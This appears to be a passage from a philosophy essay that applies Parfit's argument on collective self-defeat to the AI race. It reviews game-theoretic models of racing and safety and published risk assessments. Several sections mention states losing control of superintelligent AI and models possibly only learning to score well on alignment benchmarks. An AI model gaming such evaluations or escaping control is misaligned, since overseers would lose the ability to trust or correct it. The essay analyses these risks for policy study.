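Everybody else might well be better off if the AI companies held back, because everyone shares the risk. But then the main reason for restraint is the danger to the public, not the loss to shareholders. A company could reply that it is racing for its country, as its government expects it to. That is a much weightier reason, but it rests on the government's duty to its citizens instead of the company's duty to its investors, so the company should accept the limits on what a government may do for its citizens.

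### Putting outsiders at risk

One of those limits has nothing to do with self-defeat. Ruth may spend her savings on her daughter's swimming lessons, although the money would have done more good buying medicine for a stranger. But she may not drive past another school at 90 miles an hour to get her daughter to the lesson on time. By paying for the lessons she fails to help someone, whereas by speeding she endangers children who would otherwise be safe. M gives parents considerable freedom to favour their own children when distributing benefits, but very little freedom to endanger other people's children. Preston-Roedder includes this limit in his description of M, which requires parents to promote their children's flourishing only if they can do so without violating anyone's rights.

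The ten-party example described a party that races as withholding 9 units from people in other countries. That description is misleading if the units stand for protection against an accident that the party's own AI might cause, because it makes restraint sound like foreign aid, which a government may often refuse. A country that builds a dangerous system creates a risk for people abroad who had no say, so its restraint is more like Ruth's slowing down than like a gift of medicine.

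This makes the limit stricter than R in one respect. R lets a party race when it expects too few others to hold back, but Ruth can't excuse her speeding by saying that most other parents speed too. If racing puts outsiders at grave risk, a government ought not to race even when it expects no cooperation, unless it has some justification besides its citizens' gain.

It also doesn't matter whether the race has a winner. Suppose a country would become much richer by racing, while its rivals fell behind. M wouldn't be collectively self-defeating, so Parfit's argument wouldn't apply. But if the country's racing also added a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that killed a billion people abroad, it would cause an average of 100,000 deaths. The country's government would need a far better reason to race than faster growth at home.

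Whether racing breaks the limit depends largely on the size of the risk. Airlines fly over the houses of people who will never buy a ticket, and every country with a nuclear power station exposes its neighbours to some danger. We accept such risks when they are small, when those exposed share the benefits, or when their governments have agreed to the rules. Someone who thinks advanced AI is about as dangerous as air travel and will cure diseases in every country can reasonably deny that racing breaks the limit. Anyone who thinks the danger is much greater but still defends racing has to explain why people in Kenya or Peru should bear it so that Americans or Chinese can be first.

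Governments have two fairly good answers. One is that a rival will build the same system anyway, and less carefully, so people in Kenya are no worse off, or are even safer, if the more careful country gets there first. This could be true, but it is an argument about the safety of outsiders, so a government that relies on it has to show that its racing makes them safer, not just that its own citizens stand to gain.

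The other answer is self-defence. Most people think a government may do things to protect its citizens from attack that it may not do to make them richer, including some that endanger bystanders. If a hostile country were about to acquire an AI system that it would use as a weapon, its rivals might be justified in taking considerable risks to avoid being helpless. Even in war, though, a government may not expose foreign civilians to harm out of proportion to the threat. Nor does self-defence cover falling behind in a profitable industry, which is not an attack. Companies have a weaker case than governments, because shareholders don't need to be defended from a smaller return on their investment.

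## What formal models say about racing and safety

In the ten-party example, we stipulated how much danger each racing party adds. Since 2013, researchers have built models in which the parties choose how careful to be, so the danger depends on what they want and what they know about each other. These models let us check whether racing leaves each party worse off by its own aims, as collective self-defeat requires, or only lowers the total across all parties.

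### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

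A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning and an average result of 0.5. But if one team sticks to total safety, the other does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which lets it win two times in three and raises its average result to 0.54. The first team then does best by lowering its safety to about 0.70, the second by lowering its safety further to 0.62, and so on.

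Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5. If a team at that level cuts its safety by one more percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

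Each team still wins half the time, because both have cut the same corners. But half of all victories now end in disaster, so each team's average result has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Racing therefore leaves each team, and not just the two combined, worse off on average by its own aims.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

For *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. With capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

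| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it gives up little by taking risks that matter only if it wins. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and precautions barely slow anyone down. For example, if capabilities range up to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

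Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and for the two ignorant teams, halving it removes the risk altogether. An enmity of 1 is hard to reconcile with a duty to one's own citizens. A government that cared only about its citizens' health, prosperity and safety would much prefer a foreign AI that cured their cancers to a disaster that killed them. A government could have an enmity near 1 if it expected the winner to conquer the loser, or if it cared about being first for its own sake.

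More surprisingly, the teams are safest in every column of the table when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and two teams that learn they are nearly level will both take risks to get ahead.

This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but added luck to the contest between two states. How much a small lead matters depends on what they call decisiveness. In a very decisive race, the state that is slightly ahead almost always wins, while in an indecisive one the other state still has a good chance.

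They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that states knowing each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, increases the danger only when the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are level compete harder, while states that discover they are far apart compete less, and the second effect is larger in less decisive races. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

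A state also gains less by cutting corners when luck matters a great deal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. If the countries are equally capable and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% when technical progress is fairly predictable, but only to 54% when progress is very unpredictable. (Both results use the paper's value of 0.85 for a racing country's safety, with uncertainty set at 0.15 in the first case and 1 in the second.) A gain of four points may not justify the added danger. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their summary for the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concludes that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, but treats whether it is now as a separate question. When a moratorium is in a state's interest, a government that puts its own citizens first already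 has reason to hold back.

### Leaders and laggards

American officials often say that their country must stay ahead, and one result from Armstrong and colleagues' model supports a version of this. When every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1, and a lead of 0.9 gives 0.9. A clear leader can be more careful because a rival that far behind has given up.

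A race like this can still be worse for everyone. If the enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both teams chose total safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the laggard would get 0.2. When they race, their expected payoffs are only 0.5 and 0.1. But if the enmity is 1, the laggard gets nothing whether or not they race, so only the leader is worse off and the race isn't collectively self-defeating.

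Laggards don't always give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modelled two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, with *e* below 1, so both states would rather lose than cause a disaster.

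If the laggard is very far behind, it waits, and the risk is often at its lowest. But if the states are bitter enemies and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of success, it may deploy at once, because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can compete just as well with a version it understands better. So a leader could make its own citizens less safe by pulling slightly further ahead.

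Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, the enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version available to a state has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. If the chance is slightly higher, the laggard holds back, and above about 20% the leader does too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy a technology that neither had been using.

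In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states can end up taking risks that leave both worse off than if they could commit to caution. But the state that is behind may serve its own people by gambling. Suppose, for example, that the enmity is 1, the decisiveness is 4, and both states know that one of them is 0.69 ahead.

| | Leader's average result | Laggard's average result | Chance of disaster |
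|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose total safety | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Both race | 0.58 | 0.11 | 31% |

When they race, the leader lowers its safety to 0.83 and the laggard to 0.36. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 6% to 30%, which makes the extra danger worthwhile for it, since it would otherwise almost certainly have lost. The total falls by nearly a third, and an impartial observer would want both states to stop. But the laggard achieves its own aims better by racing, so this isn't a case of collective self-defeat.

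### Whether danger stops a race

The economist David Tan argued in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that a race can continue however great the danger. In his model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost and wins a prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both states suffer the same disaster.

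Suppose the first state to deploy loses 1 by deploying and gains 8 if the system is safe, while an unsafe system causes a disaster in which each state loses 10. If the system has an even chance of being safe, the state that deploys first can expect 4 − 5 − 1 = −2. The other state gains nothing but shares the risk, so it can expect −5. Each state would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, although both would get 0 if neither deployed.

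Making the disaster worse doesn't remove the incentive to go first. If it costs each state 100, the first to deploy can expect −47 and the other −50, so going first is still better by 3. A state's expected loss from a disaster is the same whether it leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. In this example, going first beats going second whenever the prize is above 2, but with a disaster costing 10, going first has a positive expected payoff only when the prize is above 12. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a disaster costing 100, it extends from 2 to 102.

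Racing inside this range leaves both states worse off than if neither had deployed. Above the range, their combined outcome is still worse, but one state may gain. For example, with a prize of 14 and a disaster loss of 10, the first state gains 1 on average and the second loses 5.

The cancellation assumes that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will. If the rival might wait too, the size of the danger matters a great deal, because the greater the danger, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will wait. With a loss of 10 from disaster and a prize of 8, a state does better by waiting if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will also wait. With a loss of 100, a chance of just over 6% is enough.

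Tan also considers states that each believe their own system would be safer than their rival's. This belief gives a state an extra reason to go first, equal to the cost of a disaster multiplied by the difference it sees in the two systems' chances of being safe. If it thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has 50%, and a disaster would cost 100, the extra reason is worth 10. The states most afraid of a disaster would then have the strongest reason to hurry. This is the argument that a state should race because its rival is less careful. Both sides can sincerely believe that about each other, though at most one can be right.

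Firms can get into the same position as Tan's states. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, more of them go into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though each would expect a net loss from achieving AGI. Dropping out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so they still have reason to try to win.

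According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three economists work, they also found that if a firm could convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. In that case the firms are failing by their own standards, and some may sincerely want the government to regulate all of them.

### Firms that can watch each other

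In many of these models the parties can't respond to one another once they have chosen, but real developers can speed up or slow down as they see what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate in the background. While the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

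Suppose that at full speed a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, and that safety research moves at half full speed. The firms can race, or they can both pace themselves to stay level with safety research. If the danger is the same however far ahead of safety they get, the model gives three possibilities:

- If the danger is below 10% a year, racing is better for both firms, because the extra growth outweighs the risk.
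- If it is between 10% and 20%, both firms do better by pacing than by racing, but either pattern can last. A firm whose rival will race regardless does best to race too.
- If it is above 20%, racing at all costs can't last, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

Greater danger therefore favours restraint, contrary to Tan's result. Tan's states compare going first with going second, whereas these firms can also slow down together. Racing is worse for both firms in the middle range, but it isn't directly collectively self-defeating. Two firms that pace themselves are also doing the best they can for their shareholders, so they could have reached the better result without disobeying their theory, as Parfit's two doctors could. To reach it, they need confidence in each other, as in a trust dilemma.

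In this model a leader can be careful without keeping its lead. If safety research isn't too far behind, the leader can slow down and let its rival draw level, and both then go at the safe pace. Otherwise the leader keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to danger from the systems it had already built.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its latest models for a year, it can race for that year before its rival notices. If doing safety research halves a firm's speed, the racing firm gains a lead equal to half a year's work at full speed. In the middle range, pacing can last only if firms can detect a rival's racing quickly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms might gain by letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress.

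More information helps here but did harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the parties learn different things. In that model, teams learned how strong their rivals were before making their only choice. The firms here learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, so a firm that starts to race can expect its rival to follow.

Openness isn't always enough, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further progress wouldn't be worth the danger even if its rival stood still. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain.

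Each firm may also doubt that its rival is rational. If both think the other will quite likely never stop, whatever happens, they race to ruin, although neither is like that. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse for a time, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

### What the modellers assumed

All of these results depend on how the modellers described the parties' aims. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, so the countries can choose only how fast to go. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the risks of hurrying exceed the advantage of being first, although both countries might still hurry. The model can't represent a citizen's preference that nobody build AGI for the next twenty years.

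The modellers also treat each government or firm as a single agent with one set of payoffs. But a government may gain votes from a lead that does little for its citizens, and a chief executive may enjoy winning more than the shareholders do. Parfit's argument is about the people whom leaders act for. If the payoffs describe what the leaders want, a result that is worse for every leader might not be worse for every group they represent. Experiments can test whether people who choose on behalf of a group behave like these calculating agents.

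The models also don't measure how dangerous AI is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further than most by calibrating a model to a period of very rapid AI progress. It divides the incentive to race into impatience, the part of the danger that falls on others, and the wish to beat rivals. But nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones. In the two-firm example, people who put the danger at 5%, 15% and 25% a year would disagree about whether racing was good for both firms, a failure of trust, or something at least one firm should give up for its own sake.

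Most of the models also assume that safety work slows development. Sometimes it does, as when a company spends three months testing a finished system before releasing it. But making systems follow instructions reliably makes them both safer and more useful, so a company might do that work in order to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on the size of the market. With few competitors, a richer firm may spend more on safety as well as on speed.

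People outside the race hardly appear in these models. When Fudenberg and Koh say a danger is low enough that racing is better for both firms, they count only the profits a disaster would destroy. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about anyone else's losses. A race could therefore benefit both firms' shareholders while exposing everyone else to a risk that no government should allow.

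## Whether the AI race meets the argument's conditions

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma are usually thinking of two countries or a handful of firms. Parfit thought groups this small seldom face one. Cases involving nations, business corporations or trade unions may look like the dilemma, he wrote, but they lack its central feature, because what one party does may change what enough of the others do. If a government can get its rivals to slow down by doing so itself, racing is not certain to be better for its own citizens.

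### Few parties, watching each other

Parfit's example was the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country had to decide whether to develop new weapons in secret. If only one did, it might later be able to dictate to the other. If both did, they would remain equal, but at great expense and with the insecurity of continued competition, so both would have been better off if neither had. Described like this, the arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country should develop the weapons whatever the other does.

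Parfit thought the description might fit secret research, since each country has to choose before it learns what the other has chosen. He doubted that it fit building and deploying weapons, which the other side can see and respond to. He also doubted that progress in research alone would let either country dictate to the other. The two countries also faced similar decisions repeatedly, so what one did this year might affect what the other did next year.

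Game theorists call such a series a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Parfit found the name misleading because someone who doesn't know how many rounds are left isn't in even one true dilemma. Once he counts the later effects of his choice, neither option is certain to be better for him. He has a hard question about how to achieve his aims, but this gives no reason to doubt the theory that gave him those aims.

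In the ten-party example, a party that holds back takes 2.5 units from its own people, who gain 1 unit for each other party that holds back. Restraint is therefore better for its own people if it leads more than 2.5 others, on average, to hold back too. If restraint makes each of the nine others 30 percentage points more likely to hold back, an average of 2.7 more will do so, and the party's own people gain 0.2 units. If it makes each of them only 10 points more likely to, the party's own people lose 1.6 units.

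Repetition can provide this influence. Suppose the parties choose again every year, and the other nine will hold back until someone races, then race every year from then on. A party that races gets its people 9 units this year and nothing in later years, while holding back would get them 6.5 units every year. Holding back is then better for its own people if, each year, the chance that the contest will continue for another year is above about 28%.

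Some people think AI is different because the first very capable system will settle the contest. If they are right, rivals may have no later chance to respond to a party that raced. Much AI work also resembles Parfit's case of secret research, because a rival can photograph a data centre from space but can't tell from the photograph what the models inside can do.

Firms do seem to influence one another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", which is better evidence of influence because it doesn't flatter his company. But a rival can copy a safety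 practice without giving up its place in the race, so neither remark shows that a firm could get two or three competitors to slow down by slowing down first.

If a party does have enough influence, common-sense morality, M, already requires it to hold back, and Parfit's argument has nothing to correct.

### When racing alone is worse than joint restraint

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best result for one's own people comes from racing while everyone else holds back. Fishing clearly meets this condition, because a man who fills his boat while his neighbours limit their catch isn't risking a disaster that would kill his own children. The AI race may not meet it, because a country that races alone to build very powerful AI might be risking such a disaster for its own people.

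Suppose there are two countries, and neither can influence the other. Victory is worth 100 to the winner's people, joint restraint is worth 80 to each people, and a catastrophe is worth −100. If *p* is the chance that a country racing alone causes a catastrophe, its people can expect

100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p*

This is more than 80 only if *p* is below 10%. If *p* is 5%, racing alone is worth 90, and the country should race even if it is sure its rival will hold back. If *p* is 20%, racing alone is worth only 60. The case is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that cares only about its own citizens should hold back as long as its rival does.

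What it should do if its rival races depends on further figures. Suppose that a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and that when both countries race, each is equally likely to win but the hurry makes a catastrophe more likely. The results for one country's people might be:

| Danger if one country races | Danger if both race | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only this country holds back |
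|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 35 | −5 |
| 20% | 30% | 80 | 60 | 5 | −20 |
| 20% | 50% | 80 | 60 | −25 | −20 |

The dangers in the top row put the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Those in the middle row put them in a trust dilemma, where a government should hold back if it is more than 56% confident that its rival will hold back too. With the dangers in the bottom row, racing against a rival that is also racing adds so much danger that a government should hold back whatever the rival does.

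The 10% threshold comes from the payoffs I have assumed here for illustration, and it moves when they do.

If a catastrophe counts as −1,000, racing alone is better only when the danger is below about 1.8%. If joint restraint is worth only 50, perhaps because it delays medicines that would save many lives, the threshold rises to 25%.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a trust dilemma. They assume that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They think anyone in favour of racing has to make both assumptions. On these assumptions, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state that is ahead.

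The first danger is war. A system that could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten the rival's existence, so the rival would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. It could also escape by keeping its progress secret, but that is unlikely with such large facilities. Finally, it could escape if its rivals still expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

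States racing to build powerful AI could also lose control of it. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one state a decisive lead, and that speed would leave its builders little time to learn how to control it.

Even a system under perfect control could be a disaster for the winner's own people, because the few officials or executives in charge of it could overpower everyone else in the country. Americans, for example, might lose their democracy even if America won the race. This danger matters particularly for Parfit's argument, which is about the people leaders act for.

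Katzke and Futerman use an example to explain why a state might build the system anyway. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore takes the smaller risk and builds. If a treaty with inspections cut the 20% to 5%, the government should hold back, even though its aims haven't changed.

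They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for a state that holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the payoffs are illustrative. With those in the middle row of the table above, a state needs to be 56% confident that its rival will hold back.

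They also claim that both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if there were merely a "non-negligible probability" of disaster. This holds only if victory over a restrained rival is worth little more than joint restraint. With the payoffs above, racing alone is still better at a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is hardly negligible. If states want only to survive, the condition is plausible, since a country that is already safe from its rival gains little by dominating it. With victory worth 82 instead of 100, racing alone is better only if the danger is below about 1.1%. But a government that wants dominance for its own sake may value victory much more highly, and American officials have often spoken as if they do.

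The countries may also be in different positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* describes one outcome in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. More trust wouldn't help there, because the laggard would race even if it were sure of the leader's restraint.

Before most of this work, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, had named five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is high trust, or confidence that the others will cooperate. The rest concern the payoffs, and we can measure their effect on the trust dilemma in the table, where a country needs to be 56% confident in its rival:

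| Factor | Change to the payoffs | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth 90, not 80 | 45% |
| Low exposure | Lone restraint is worth −10, not −20 | 43% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth 50, not 60 | 45% |
| Shared downside | Joint racing is worth −5, not 5 | 43% |

Askell and her co-authors thought that some of the obstacles were mistaken beliefs. For example, people might focus on who gains more when they should consider how much each side gains, or they might overestimate how much their interests conflict. Correcting those beliefs could make cooperation easier without changing anything else.

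### How large the danger is

Whether a government should want to race alone depends heavily on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium puts the danger from racing at 15%, a figure they base on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of those researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

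These numbers are close to the 10% threshold, but the threshold concerns the chance that one country causes a catastrophe by racing while its rival holds back. A researcher forecasting the next decade is probably imagining that nearly everyone is racing, and a lone racer with a comfortable lead might be less dangerous.

Evidence from actual systems is more reassuring, though only about the recent past. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

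Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, read Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they thought the company was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

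Their reason for agreeing gives little support for racing. If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, a race to make them stronger removes that protection. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

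Ajeya Cotra thinks that nobody can yet measure this kind of danger well, because there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI system might try to undermine human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them.

Two governments could look at the same evidence and reach very different estimates. Suppose one believes the figures in the top row of the payoff table and the other believes those in the middle row. The optimistic government will race whatever its rival does. The pessimistic one would hold back if its rival did, but it knows its rival won't, so it races too. The optimist then expects 35 for its own people and the pessimist expects 5, when joint restraint would have given each 80. Parfit's revised morality, R, would help, and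 only the optimist would need to adopt it, since the pessimist is already willing to hold back if its rival does.

### Whether every party loses

The AI race may be a dilemma of the kind Parfit described even for a country that wins by luck. If the race ends safely, the winner's people get 100, when joint restraint would have given them 80. That seems not to fit Parfit's definition of self-defeat, which requires every party to do worse. But he also described a variant, the Risky Dilemma, in which each party secures an expected benefit for itself and everyone's expected benefit falls as a result. This variant depends on what the parties could expect beforehand, so a good outcome for one of them doesn't rule it out.

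If a country has good reason to expect a safe victory, it may achieve its own aims better by racing than by joint restraint, and Parfit's argument then does not apply to it. Suppose the country is certain to win, and let *p* now be the danger when both countries race. Its people can expect 100 − 200*p* from the race, which is better than joint restraint if *p* is below 10%. If *p* is 5%, the country needs to be about 90% sure of winning for racing to be better.

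The best current case for staying ahead comes from people who take the danger seriously. In a November 2026 essay that also called for slowing down, Amodei wrote, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He believes that the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and that the right choices can make it very small. He therefore thinks companies in democratic countries should slow down together while the United States keeps its lead and its controls on chip exports.

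Others put more weight on what a rival could do with a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

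This is a serious argument against holding back alone. Suppose a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad for Americans as a catastrophe, and count it as −80 instead of 0. With the dangers in the middle row of the table, lone restraint is then worth −84 to Americans and a two-sided race −23. Their government now needs to be about 75% confident that China will hold back, up from 56%, for restraint to be the better choice. But racing alone is still worth 60 and joint restraint 80. So fear of a Chinese victory, however terrible, gives the United States no reason to turn down joint restraint that it could rely on.

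To justify racing even then, one has to argue that the danger is small or that victory is worth much more than joint restraint. Amodei instead thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants democratic governments to seek as much coordination with authoritarian ones as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. His position fits a government in a trust dilemma much better than one in a prisoner's dilemma.

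In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in the best models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Katzke and Futerman make much the same point. The greater the advantage a racing government expects from AI, the harder it is to believe that the danger is below 10%.

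Both sides can also be overconfident about winning. Suppose two equally matched countries each think they have a 92% chance of winning, and both put the danger at 5%. Each expects about 82 from the race, slightly more than the 80 it would get from joint restraint, so each concludes that it is an exception to Parfit's argument. Both are wrong, because they are equally likely to win and the race is therefore worth only 42.5 to each.

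The race may not be self-defeating for every firm. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the industry as a few unencumbered companies in "an outright race" for market share and investors' money, and thinks Anthropic is winning. The company has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. So far, its investors have probably done better than they would have if every firm had held back. Investors in a losing company might prefer a joint slowdown, but self-defeat requires everyone's aims to suffer. If the race caused a catastrophe, Anthropic's investors could still end up worse off, along with everyone else on Earth.

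### Whether there is a race

Parfit's argument also assumes that the parties are really competing. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued since 2025 that the race between the United States and China is partly rhetoric, and the title of his chapter calls it "the most dangerous fiction". Katzke and Futerman made a similar point at the end of 2024. A congressional commission had just recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, but most American policymakers still wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require racing to build superintelligence.

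It has become harder to deny that the United States is racing, now that its government has announced a race for "Super Intelligence" on its website. Whether China is racing is less clear. Alibaba's roadmap shows that at least one Chinese company has the same ambition, but it doesn't show that the government does, and official Chinese documents don't describe a race to be first.

Whether the rhetoric could create a race depends on which dilemma the countries are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, false stories about China would make no difference to what an American government should do. In a trust dilemma, they could be disastrous, because they could start a race that neither country wanted. If each government would hold back when it was 56% confident that the other would too, a story that lowered its confidence to 40% would be enough to start one. Each would then see the other racing and conclude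 that the story had been true.

Another doubt is how much the winner would gain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities. A hospital that gets a better model six months before a foreign hospital may still take years to reorganise its work around it. If they are right, a country that comes second in the race to build a model loses much less than American officials suppose.

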